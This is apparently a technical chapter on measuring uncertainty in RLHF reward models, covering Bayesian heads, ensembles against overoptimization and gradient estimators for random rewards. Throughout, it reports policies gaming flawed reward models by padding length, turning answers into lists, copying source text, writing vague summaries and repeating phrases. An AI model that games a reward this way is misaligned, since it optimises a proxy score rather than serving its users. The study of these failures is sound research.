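The linear head computes its uncertainty only from z and the comparisons. If the backbone maps two responses to the same vector, they get the same reward and the same error bar, even if raters would find one excellent and the other worthless. For example, if the backbone does not encode whether a citation is real, an answer with invented citations gets a vector close to those of well-supported answers in the training data, so its uncertainty is small.

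Brown and colleagues ran into this problem in the game Seaquest. A policy of doing nothing scored no points, but the posterior confidently overestimated its return, giving it a high average and a high lower bound. Adding one ranked recording of a player doing nothing fixed the bound, but someone had to suspect that policy first. The paper lists good features among the conditions for its bounds to be safe, and leaves detecting missing features to future work.

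Their ablation shows how much the features matter when the Bayesian step stays the same. With features from the auxiliary tasks alone, the policy trained on the average reward scored about 180 in Beam Rider and zero in Enduro, a racing game. With features from the ranking loss alone, it scored 3,817 and 473. Combining both raised the Beam Rider score above 5,500, though in Space Invaders the ranking loss alone did better than the combination. *RewardUQ* also found that features matter for language models. With a general-purpose backbone, heads on frozen features did worse than methods that train deeper layers, but they improved a great deal with a backbone already trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

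The natural remedy is to tune the backbone for reward modeling before freezing it. This improves the features, but the posterior still leaves out uncertainty about them. Brown and colleagues used the same 12 recordings to train the features and to compute the posterior, so they counted the data twice, and their result doesn't account for the different features that other recordings would have produced. Laplace-LoRA addresses part of this by letting deeper weights vary, but only close to the one solution that training found.

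Extrapolation remains a problem even with perfect features. In the two-feature example, suppose the first feature is length and the longer answer won all three comparisons. For a response with features (t, 0), the reward is 0.88t and the unweighted uncertainty is 0.5t. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.38t, which still grows without limit, so a policy would keep padding its answers. Subtracting the variance gives 0.88t − 0.25t², which peaks at t = 1.76 and then falls. Many language models normalize z, which bounds its norm and softens the effect. But a linear head does not by itself protect against a trend that holds in the data and fails beyond them, and whether the penalty does depends on the form and size the developer chooses.

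## Ensembles of reward models as a defence against overoptimization

The Laplace approximation describes the uncertainty around one trained model. A simpler way to get a range of plausible models is to train several. Their scores should be similar where the comparisons determine the reward. Elsewhere, the scores depend on chance differences in training, so disagreement between the models can be used to measure epistemic uncertainty. Ensembles need no Hessian and no change to the network, and *RewardUQ* calls them the predominant approach to uncertainty in reward models.

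### Training the members

A typical ensemble has k = 5 members. Each has its own parameters and is trained independently on the same comparisons with a Bradley–Terry loss. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fine-tuned five copies of one pretrained model with different random seeds. The seed sets the initial weights of the reward head and the order of the training data. One can also train each member on a different random sample of the comparisons, but Coste and colleagues decided against this because models trained on less data have a higher validation loss and perform worse.

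Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model also start with the same features, which limits how much they can differ. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google measured this limit. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size.

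On held-out data like the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Optimizing against one of them revealed differences. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, and the other models rescored its choice. The first model scored its chosen summaries 2.21 points higher than a random one. Models with the same pretraining put the gain at 1.96 points (89% of the original estimate), and models with different pretraining put it at 1.68 (76%). Some of a reward model's errors therefore come from its pretraining, and fine-tuning it again with a new seed will not expose them.

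### The free constant

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on reward differences, so adding any constant $C_i(x)$ to all of member i's rewards $r_i$ for prompt x leaves its loss unchanged. With a single reward model, this doesn't affect best-of-n sampling because the responses keep the same ranking. In an ensemble, each member can end up with a different constant.

Suppose two members score two responses to one prompt. Both give response A a score of 1. They disagree about response B, which gets 2 from one member and −1 from the other. Now add 4 to both of the second member's scores, which leaves all its predictions unchanged:

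| | A: 1 and 1 | B: 2 and −1 | A after the shift: 1 and 5 | B after the shift: 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Minimum | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Variance | 0 | 2.25 | 4 | 0.25 |

The mean still favors A, but the minimum now favors B, and the variance is now largest for the response on which the members agreed. In general,

$$\mathrm{Var}_i(r_i + C_i) = \mathrm{Var}_i(r_i) + \mathrm{Var}_i(C_i) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_i(r_i, C_i).$$

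The covariance can change the ranking of responses to a prompt because it varies between them, while the middle term is the same for all of them.

Eisenstein and colleagues solve the problem with a small extra term. Written as a loss for one comparison, it is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}} = -\log\sigma(r^+ - r^-) + \eta\,(r^+ + r^-)^2, \qquad \eta = 0.01.$$

(The paper prints the term with a plus sign in an objective it maximizes. This must be a slip, since it would favor large sums.) Adding C to both rewards leaves the first term unchanged but changes the sum by 2C, so the loss is lowest when the two rewards add up to zero. A gap of 0.8 then becomes 0.4 and −0.4 in every member, so the members' scores can be compared.

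Centering sets the reward's free constant only on training prompts and may not generalize to new ones. It also centers every pair of responses at zero regardless of quality, so two excellent responses to one prompt have the same average reward as two terrible responses to another. Reward models that learn from ratings of single responses have no free constant, so they do not need the centering term.

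The constant also matters when interpreting reported disagreement between reward models. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models with identical settings, starting from Google's Gemma-2B and using about 50,000 comparisons. The ten gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. Because the loss was plain Bradley–Terry, some of that spread may come from constant offsets that don't affect how each model ranks answers. The spread in the score difference between two answers would be better evidence of disagreement.

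### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste and colleagues were the first to test ensembles against overoptimization in language models. They followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, using open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold reward model had 7 billion. They generated two responses to each of 46,000 instructions with the policy, labelled the preferred response with the gold model, and trained proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters on these labels. Because human raters often disagree, they made a second dataset with 25% of the labels flipped at random.

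They compared three ways to turn five scores into one reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac1k\sum_i r_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (r_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2 .$$

Using the minimum score is called worst-case optimization, and subtracting λ times the variance from the mean is called uncertainty-weighted optimization. Both are close to members of one family of risk-averse averages, which runs from the mean to the minimum as risk aversion grows. Suppose four members score a response at 1 and a fifth, which has a flaw, scores it at 6. The mean is 2, the minimum is 1, and with λ = 0.5 the variance penalty gives 0. If all five score another response at 1.5, all three rules give it 1.5. The mean therefore ranks the response that exploits the flawed member higher, while the other two rules rank the safe one higher. The minimum protects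 against overrating as long as one member scores the response correctly, but it can reject a good response because one member underrates it.

For best-of-n sampling, they drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, all three rules (mean, minimum and variance penalty) achieved a final gold reward about 30% higher than that of the average single reward model. With noisy labels, the gain was about 75% (the abstract gives "up to 70%"). The mean showed overoptimization when labels were noisy, but the minimum and variance penalty showed none with either kind of label.

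Percentage improvements in reward are hard to interpret because reward has no natural zero, a problem that win rates avoid. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a single model's on about 58% of prompts under every rule. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty. By this measure, the improvement is real but looks smaller than the 75% improvement in reward, and the mean did almost as well as the cautious rules.

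The team also trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, which changes the policy in small steps. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum reward across the ensemble or penalizing the variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. With a small KL coefficient of 0.01, both methods prevented it with little loss in final gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that it improved far less.

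The members' disagreement during PPO suggests why. With noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized their mean, so the policy was moving towards responses that only some members scored highly. With the variance penalty, it grew by only 20%. Four members did about as well as five, but three did noticeably worse. Validation loss did not predict which single models would lead to overoptimization. In best-of-n, the model with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

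In the sample answers to a question about the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained against one reward model named the right airport and then repeated that it was a major hub until it ran out of space. Policies trained with the ensemble minimum and the variance penalty gave more varied answers, but one put the same airport 43 miles from the city and the other put it 70 miles away. The ensemble stopped the repetition, which the gold model scored badly, but neither the proxies nor the gold model could reliably check a distance.

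### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues worked with human labels instead of a gold model's. Their tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without adding facts. They compared fine-tuning ensembles, whose five members share a pretrained model, with pretraining ensembles, whose members do not. An 11-billion-parameter T5 (T5-XXL), fine-tuned on the same data, served as the evaluator. For Reddit summaries the results were:

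| | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 win rate, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Best-of-64 win rate, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Best-of-64 win rate, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Reward after PPO, 220M | −1.78 | −1.94 | −0.87 |
| Reward after PPO, 770M | 1.43 | 1.48 | 2.01 |
| Reward after PPO, 3B | 1.73 | 2.21 | 2.43 |

The win rates are measured against the policy before optimization and use the mean to combine the ensemble's rewards. The PPO rows use the median and the weakest KL penalty, 0.01. Pretraining ensembles were best in every row. Fine-tuning ensembles usually beat a single model too, but by a smaller margin. In best-of-64, a single 3-billion-parameter model matched a pretraining ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models, although the ensemble has slightly more parameters in total. After PPO, the ensemble scored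 higher, 2.01 to 1.73.

The choice of rule for combining rewards mattered little. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the cautious rules did slightly better only with small reward models on Reddit summaries. In the assistant task, best-of-32 win rates with 3-billion-parameter models were 77.9% for a single model, 80.5% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 81.6% for a pretraining ensemble. On the factuality task, ensembles helped little, and both kinds did about equally well.

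Overoptimization remained in some runs. With 220-million-parameter reward models on Reddit summaries, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's reward from −0.40 to −1.78 for a single model and from −0.35 to −0.87 for a pretraining ensemble. The evaluator was trained on the same data as the reward models, so it could share their errors. The team therefore also used PaLM 2, a large language model that had not been trained on the preference data, to judge the outputs. Ensembles still beat single models under this evaluation, but there were more cases in which the win rate fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

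They then looked at how the trained policies wrote, and found five habits that pretraining ensembles did not prevent:

- In the assistant task, about half of the answers became lists. In the human data, about 8% of answers were lists, among preferred and rejected ones alike.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post doubled too. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but nothing close to the amounts the policy produced.
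- News summaries became very short and left out numbers. A summary that claims little contains few errors, so every member gave it a high factuality score.

A simple model of the errors makes the limit plain. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and split member i's score into

$$r_i = r^* + b + \varepsilon_i,$$

where b is an error that all members share and $\varepsilon_i$ is independent between members, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Averaging k members reduces the variance of the independent part to $s^2/k$, so with five members its standard deviation falls to 45% of what it was. The shared error b stays. It also cancels out of every difference between members, so the measured disagreement contains no trace of it. The minimum and the variance penalty use only those differences to decide how far to go below the mean, and so they cannot correct b either.

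*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for policies. If the members' errors average to zero, the gold reward of a policy trained on an ensemble of n members approaches the best achievable value at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. If the members share a bias, adding members instead brings the policy closer to the one that is optimal for the biased reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the shared errors come from extrapolation. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the data. Optimization can push the policy into that region, where all members may be wrong in the same way.

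### Eliminated or only mitigated

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they only mitigate it. Most of the difference comes from the source of the labels. When a gold model provides the labels, its scores define quality. If it scores long answers higher, the proxies will learn to do the same, and this will count as success in the experiment. The errors that Coste and colleagues added were random flips, which no feature of a response predicts. All five members were trained on the same flipped labels, but the flips had no pattern that would push every member in the same direction, so averaging and conservative aggregation work well. Human labels contain regular patterns, such as a mild preference for length, and every member learns these.

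The two teams also looked for different things. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score, while Eisenstein and colleagues used a second evaluator and examined the text by hand. The lists and the copying came to light only through that inspection. PPO training also differed. Coste and colleagues usually stopped after 3,000 steps, though one longer run of 10,000 steps with a small KL penalty stayed stable. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at every penalty, to get close to convergence. (Step counts from different set-ups are only roughly comparable.)

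The results are compatible because ensembles remove much of the error that varies between members but none of the error that all members share, and the error in the first experiment was mostly the kind that varies. Even in that experiment, the claim that ensembles "eliminate" overoptimization holds only for best-of-n sampling and PPO with a KL penalty. PPO without the penalty still overoptimized.

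### Cheaper ensembles

Full ensembles are expensive. Banerjee and Gopalan's ten models with 2 billion parameters took about 90 gigabytes of storage, and a pretraining ensemble multiplies the most expensive stage of all. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to share most of the network. For five members, the options compare as follows:

| | Stored | Backbone runs per response | Where members can differ |
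|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | 5 models | 5 | Everywhere |
| Separate fine-tuning | 5 models | 5 | In what fine-tuning changes |
| LoRA adapters | 1 model, 5 adapters | 5 | In the adapters and heads |
| Several heads | 1 model, 5 heads | 1 | In the heads |
| Averaged weights | 1 model | 1 | Nowhere |

Adapters save memory but little computation, because each one alters the backbone's internal states and so needs its own pass through the network. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that plain adapter ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates. They suspect that the members are too alike. An adapter's correction BA starts at zero because B does, so all members begin with the same backbone and learn only small updates to it.

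Their remedy rewards differences between the adapters. They stack the matrices $A_1,\dots,A_N$ of the N members into one tall matrix A and maximize

$$\sum \log\sigma\bigl(\bar r(x,y^+) - \bar r(x,y^-)\bigr) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert A\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F},$$

where $\bar r$ is the members' average reward, $\lVert A\rVert_*$ is the sum of A's singular values and $\lVert A\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio measures how many independent directions the adapters use. With five rank-1 adapters, it is 1 if all five are identical and $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ if they are perpendicular and equally long. Zhai and colleagues report that penalizing rewards by the resulting standard deviation was pivotal in reducing overoptimization, in tests with policies of up to 7 billion parameters.

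This objective fits only the average reward to the data, whereas an ordinary ensemble fits every member. If one member's scores rise by some function g and another's fall by g, the average stays the same, so fitting the data does not prevent the two from disagreeing on familiar responses. Disagreement is informative when members have to agree wherever there is evidence, and this objective does not require that. The adapters can also differ without producing different rewards, because the ratio depends only on the matrices A and not on what the rest of the network does with them.

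Putting several heads on one backbone takes even less compute. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained three linear heads together with their shared backbone and used the minimum as the reward. The policy and proxy had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Over three seeds, the gold reward after PPO was similar to that of an ensemble of three complete models, but the multi-head model needed one pass through the data instead of three. Ahmed and colleagues justify using three members by stating that earlier work found no gain from a fourth or fifth. However, Coste and colleagues reported a clear gap between three and four, so both ensembles here may have been too small to show their full benefit.

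Heads that receive the same vector z can still disagree where the comparisons don't constrain their weights. If the backbone were frozen, the Bradley–Terry loss would be convex in the head's weights, and fully trained heads would agree in every direction that the comparisons cover. In directions without any comparisons, the gradient is zero and each head keeps its random initial weights, so the disagreement there comes entirely from initialization, much as the Bayesian linear head's uncertainty comes from the prior. Training the backbone as well complicates this, but the heads still cannot disagree about anything that z leaves out. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) compared heads with adapters, and according to a later summary in *UMM-RM* (2025), the adapters were more effective against reward hacking.

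Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, got more variety from the heads by sending each training example to one randomly chosen head. They put five heads on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The most confident head, the one with the smallest standard deviation, supplies a "nominal" reward. PPO then maximizes a blend:

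$$J = \alpha\, J_{\text{nominal}} + (1-\alpha)\, J_{\min}.$$

After 800 training steps, average accuracy on a set of benchmarks was 2.4% higher with α = 0.4 and 2.0% higher with α = 0.6 than with the nominal reward alone. These benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, so the higher scores show that training did less damage to the model's abilities, but they don't show whether people would prefer its answers. Training on the minimum beat training on the maximum on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and training on the mean fell in between.

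Yan and colleagues partly explain the advantage of the minimum by its narrower range, which gives the policy less variation to exploit when the rewards are mostly noise. This cannot be the whole explanation, because averaging narrows the range even more. For five independent standard normal rewards, the standard deviation is 0.67 for the minimum and 0.45 for the mean. The results better fit their other suggestion, that underrating a good answer does little harm when many good answers exist, while overrating a bad one can push the policy toward bad answers.

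Weight averaging, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, goes furthest in cutting costs. One fine-tunes several reward models and averages their parameters into a single model, $\bar\theta = \frac1k\sum_i\theta_i$. If the members lie close together, a linear approximation around $\bar\theta$ gives

$$\frac1k\sum_i r_{\theta_i}(x,y) \approx r_{\bar\theta}(x,y) + \nabla_\theta r_{\bar\theta}(x,y)^\top\,\frac1k\sum_i(\theta_i-\bar\theta) = r_{\bar\theta}(x,y),$$

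because the deviations from the average sum to zero. The merged model therefore approximates the ensemble's mean at the cost of one model. *UMM-RM* credits the method with more reliable scores on unfamiliar inputs. But the members have to start from the same pretrained model for the approximation to hold, which rules out the more diverse pretraining ensembles. And once only one model is left, there is no disagreement to measure, so neither the minimum nor a variance penalty is available.

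### Tests in 2026

Newer experiments are less favorable to ensembles. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared a three-member ensemble and its uncertainty penalty with ordinary training on a single reward model. The reinforcement learning algorithm was Dr. GRPO, which samples eight responses per prompt and measures each one against the group's average. The table gives the share of prompts on which a gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference answer:

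| Task and policy | Before training | Single reward model | Ensemble with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

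On summaries, the ensemble did worse than a single model every time. In the first row, training with the ensemble left the policy worse than before, and one of the policy's summaries consisted largely of the word "help". On general instructions, training with a single model made the policy worse, while training with the ensemble left its results almost unchanged.

The members in this table were smaller than the single model, to keep the total size similar. Their smaller size does not explain the result in the first row, where three full-size members scored 5.9%. Ono and colleagues describe only the plain Bradley–Terry loss, so offsets between members could have distorted the penalty, but Coste and colleagues also describe only that loss, and their penalty worked. Ono and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own, and they list the settings they tried for the other baselines but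 not for the ensemble's penalty. The ensemble results for the two larger summary policies and for both instruction policies come from a single seed. All the policies are small and come from 2023 and 2024 model families, so the experiment doesn't settle how ensembles would perform with the much stronger models of late 2026.

Using different judges does not eliminate shared errors either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), language models judged a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems, and their judgments served as the reward. The reward rose more smoothly with several judges than with one, but late in training accuracy still fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned patterns of faulty reasoning that most judges accepted.

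## How gradients are computed when the reward is random

An ensemble expresses uncertainty through several scores. A single network can instead output a mean and a standard deviation for each response, which makes the reward a random variable. The training loss then contains an average over the reward's possible values, and gradient descent requires the gradient of that average.

Take two responses with independent Gaussian rewards, $r_A$ with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.6, and $r_B$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8. Their difference $\Delta = r_A - r_B$ is Gaussian too, with mean and standard deviation

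$$m = \mu_A - \mu_B = 1, \qquad s = \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2} = \sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1.$$

Let f(Δ) be the probability that a rater picks A when the rewards differ by Δ. If the rater did pick A, the loss and its gradient are

$$\mathcal L = -\log p, \qquad p = \mathbb E[f(\Delta)], \qquad \nabla\mathcal L = -\frac{\nabla p}{p}.$$

Computing the gradient therefore requires p and its slopes in m and s. Ordinary backpropagation then uses the chain rule to get the gradients for the network's parameters. For example, a small change in $s_A$ changes s by $s_A/s = 0.6$ times as much.

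### Formulas that need no sampling

The simplest choice rule is that the higher reward always wins. Then p is the probability that Δ is positive, which is Thurstone's formula:

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac ms\right), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial m} = -\frac{\varphi(m/s)}{s\,\Phi(m/s)}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial s} = \frac{m\,\varphi(m/s)}{s^2\,\Phi(m/s)},$$

where φ is the standard normal density. For the example pair, p is 0.841 and the slopes are −0.288 and 0.288, so training raises m and lowers s. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use this loss for a model that outputs a mean and a variance.

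The formula is exact and takes little compute, but the loss depends only on the ratio m/s, so doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves it unchanged. Its slope can also become very large. Suppose m is 1 and s is 0.1, so the mean rewards are ten standard deviations apart. If the rater picks B, the response with the lower mean, the slope in m is about 101, whereas under the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss it never exceeds 1.

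The other common choice rule keeps the Bradley–Terry formula, $f = \sigma$, so that the rater adds noise even when both rewards are known. The result is the logistic-normal integral:

$$p = \int \sigma(m + s\varepsilon)\,\varphi(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon .$$

It has no closed form. Numerical quadrature replaces the integral with a weighted sum over a few fixed values of ε. With the three-point Gauss–Hermite rule, these values are 0 and ±√3, and their weights are 2/3 and 1/6:

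$$p \approx \tfrac23\,\sigma(1) + \tfrac16\,\sigma(2.73) + \tfrac16\,\sigma(-0.73) = 0.698.$$

Five quadrature points give 0.697, which is correct to three decimals. The integral has only one dimension because the two Gaussian rewards reduce to a single Gaussian difference. This avoids the problem that Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) warn about in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, where quadrature is ineffective for the high-dimensional integrals typical of machine learning. Each extra point requires one more evaluation of the logistic function and no extra pass through the backbone.

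A well-known approximation avoids even the sum. The logistic curve resembles a normal distribution function, $\sigma(t) \approx \Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,t)$, where the constant makes the slopes at zero equal. The integral of Φ against a Gaussian is known exactly, and converting the result back gives

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

For the example, the denominator is 1.18 and p is 0.700. The slope in m is 0.178, which matches the slope of the true integral to three decimals. The slope in s is −0.050 instead of −0.053, an error of about 5%.

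| Method | Probability that the rater picks A |
|---|---|
| Higher reward always wins | 0.841 |
| Logistic integral | 0.697 |
| Approximation to the logistic integral | 0.700 |
| Logistic function of the mean difference, variance ignored | 0.731 |

The gap between 0.841 and 0.697 arises because the logistic choice rule adds rater noise to the random rewards, not because of numerical error.

### The pathwise gradient

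Sampling becomes useful when the reward distribution has no convenient integral. The pathwise gradient, also known as the reparameterization trick, writes the random reward as mean plus scale times noise, $\Delta = m + s\varepsilon$, where ε is a standard normal draw that does not depend on the network. Once ε is fixed, the choice probability is an ordinary differentiable function of m and s. The derivative can therefore move inside the average:

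$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial m} = \mathbb E[\sigma'(m+s\varepsilon)], \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial s} = \mathbb E[\sigma'(m+s\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon], \qquad \sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma).$$

A draw of ε = 0.5 gives Δ = 1.5 and an estimate of 0.149 for the slope in m. With ε = −0.5, Δ is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.235. The average over all draws is 0.178, and the variance of a single-draw estimate is about 0.004. The variance is small because each estimate is a value of σ′, which always lies between 0 and one quarter.

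These estimates are unbiased, meaning they equal the true slope on average. Mohamed and colleagues prefer unbiased estimates because they guarantee that stochastic optimization converges. Low variance also matters because it allows larger training steps.

The pathwise method fails when f has a jump. If the higher reward always wins, f is 0 for negative differences and 1 for positive ones, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. Every pathwise sample then gives a slope of zero, while the true slope of $\Phi(m/s)$ in m is 0.242. Using this choice rule requires the exact formula or a different estimator.

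### The score-function gradient

The score-function gradient, or REINFORCE, does not differentiate f. It differentiates the probability of drawing each value of Δ. Let g be the density of Δ. Since $\partial g/\partial m = g\;\partial\log g/\partial m$,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial m} = \int f(\Delta)\,\frac{\partial g(\Delta)}{\partial m}\,d\Delta = \mathbb E\!\left[f(\Delta)\,\frac{\partial \log g(\Delta)}{\partial m}\right] = \mathbb E\!\left[f(\Delta)\,\frac{\Delta-m}{s^2}\right].$$

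In the derivative with respect to $s$, $f$ is multiplied by $\bigl((\Delta-m)^2 - s^2\bigr)/s^3$. Training makes draws with a high $f$ more likely, without using the derivative of $f$ with respect to the draw.

That lack of information makes the estimate noisy. The draw ε = 0.5 now gives 0.818 × 0.5 = 0.41, and ε = −0.5 gives 0.622 × (−0.5) = −0.31. The average over all draws is still 0.178, but the variance of a single-draw estimate is 0.47, more than 120 times the pathwise variance.

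Most of the noise comes from the fact that f is always positive. Every draw above the mean pushes m up and every draw below it pushes m down, and the signal is only the small excess of one push over the other. Subtracting a baseline b from f removes most of this:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial m} = \mathbb E\!\left[(f(\Delta)-b)\,\frac{\Delta-m}{s^2}\right].$$

The average does not change because $\Delta-m$ averages to zero. With b equal to the average choice probability, 0.697, the two draws give 0.06 and 0.04, and the variance falls from 0.47 to 0.06. The best constant baseline for this pair, 0.644, lowers the variance only slightly further, to 0.054. Even with a baseline, the method needs about 15 times as many samples as the pathwise gradient to reach the same precision.

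In *Order-Grad*, Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026) state that for the gradient estimate to be unbiased, the baseline must not depend on the draw whose log-probability it multiplies. The average over the other draws in the batch, which they call a leave-one-out baseline, meets this condition. If the average includes the current draw, the expected gradient is multiplied by 1 − 1/G for a batch of G draws. With G = 4, this makes the step a quarter smaller but doesn't change its direction.

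The difference between the estimators depends strongly on s. The table gives the variance of one draw's estimate of the slope in m:

| Estimator | s = 1 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pathwise | 0.004 | 0.00008 |
| Score-function, no baseline | 0.47 | 53 |
| Score-function, baseline equal to p | 0.06 | 0.08 |

As the reward becomes less random, the pathwise gradient approaches the exact derivative of an ordinary reward model. The plain score-function gradient gets worse because it divides by s, which shrinks. A baseline is therefore nearly essential for the score-function gradient when the reward has fairly little randomness.

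These figures apply when the density of the difference is known. If the model draws the two rewards separately and uses only the log-probability of $r_A$ to estimate the slope in $\mu_A$, the estimate's variance at s = 1 is 1.39 without a baseline and 0.12 with one. The noise in $r_B$ affects the outcome but provides no information about $\mu_A$.

### How the number of samples changes what is learned

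An unbiased estimate of p does not give an unbiased estimate of the loss. Suppose the program draws K differences and computes

$$\hat{\mathcal L}_K = -\log \hat p_K, \qquad \hat p_K = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \sigma(\Delta_k).$$

The average of $\hat p_K$ is exactly p. But the negative logarithm is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of $-\log \hat p_K$ is larger than $-\log p$. For the example pair, the true loss is 0.361 and the average one-sample loss is 0.407. For larger K, the excess is about

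$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\sigma(\Delta))}{2Kp^2} \approx \frac{0.034}{K},$$

so ten samples bring the average to about 0.365.

An error of 0.046 in the loss looks harmless, but it changes the gradient in s. With one sample, the expected loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, the Bradley–Terry loss at a random reward difference. That loss is convex in Δ, so spreading Δ around its mean always raises it. The slope in s is

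$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\,\mathbb E[-\log\sigma(m+s\varepsilon)] = s\,\mathbb E[\sigma'(\Delta)] > 0,$$

and it is the same whether the rater picks A or B. One-sample training therefore pushes the variance towards zero on every pair, however much the raters disagree. If nothing else in the loss holds it up, the model turns back into an ordinary reward model.

With unlimited samples, the loss is $-\log\mathbb E[\sigma(\Delta)]$ and the slope in s can have either sign. If the rater picks A, as the model expected, more spread lowers p and raises the loss. If the rater picks B, the model gave that outcome a probability of only 0.303. More spread raises this probability, because it makes it more likely that B's reward is the higher one. The slope of the expected loss in s for the example pair is:

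| Samples inside the logarithm | Rater picks A | Rater picks B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| Unlimited | 0.08 | −0.17 |

A negative slope means that training increases the variance. The gradient of the K-sample loss shows how this happens:

$$\nabla\hat{\mathcal L}_K = -\sum_{k=1}^K w_k\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta_k)\bigr)\nabla\Delta_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\sigma(\Delta_k)}{\sum_j \sigma(\Delta_j)},$$

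where Δ is now the reward of the response the rater chose minus the reward of the other. With several samples, the weights $w_k$ favor the draws that happened to agree with the rater. On a pair that the model gets wrong, those draws lie far from the mean, and moving the rewards further in their direction widens the distribution. With one sample, the only weight is 1 and this effect disappears.

When many raters judge the pair, one can average the two columns of the table. With unlimited samples, the variance grows if fewer than 69.7% of raters pick A, which is exactly when the model is overconfident. With two samples, it grows only if fewer than about 13% pick A, so two-sample training would still shrink the variance on a pair that splits raters evenly. Two developers using the same network and data could therefore get very different error bars just by choosing different values of K.

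For a Gaussian reward, the bias is easy to remedy, because quadrature has almost none and a thousand pathwise samples take almost no extra compute once the backbone has run. The number of samples is a serious constraint when each one takes a lot of compute.

### Scores that a language model writes out

Samples are expensive in generative reward models, language models that judge a response by writing text. The model reads the prompt and the response, writes a critique, and ends with a score such as 7.5. Running it again can produce a different critique and a different score, so the reward is random without any Gaussian head. The network defines the probability of critique c and score u as

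$$P_\theta(c,u\mid x,y) = P_\theta(c\mid x,y)\;P_\theta(u\mid x,y,c).$$

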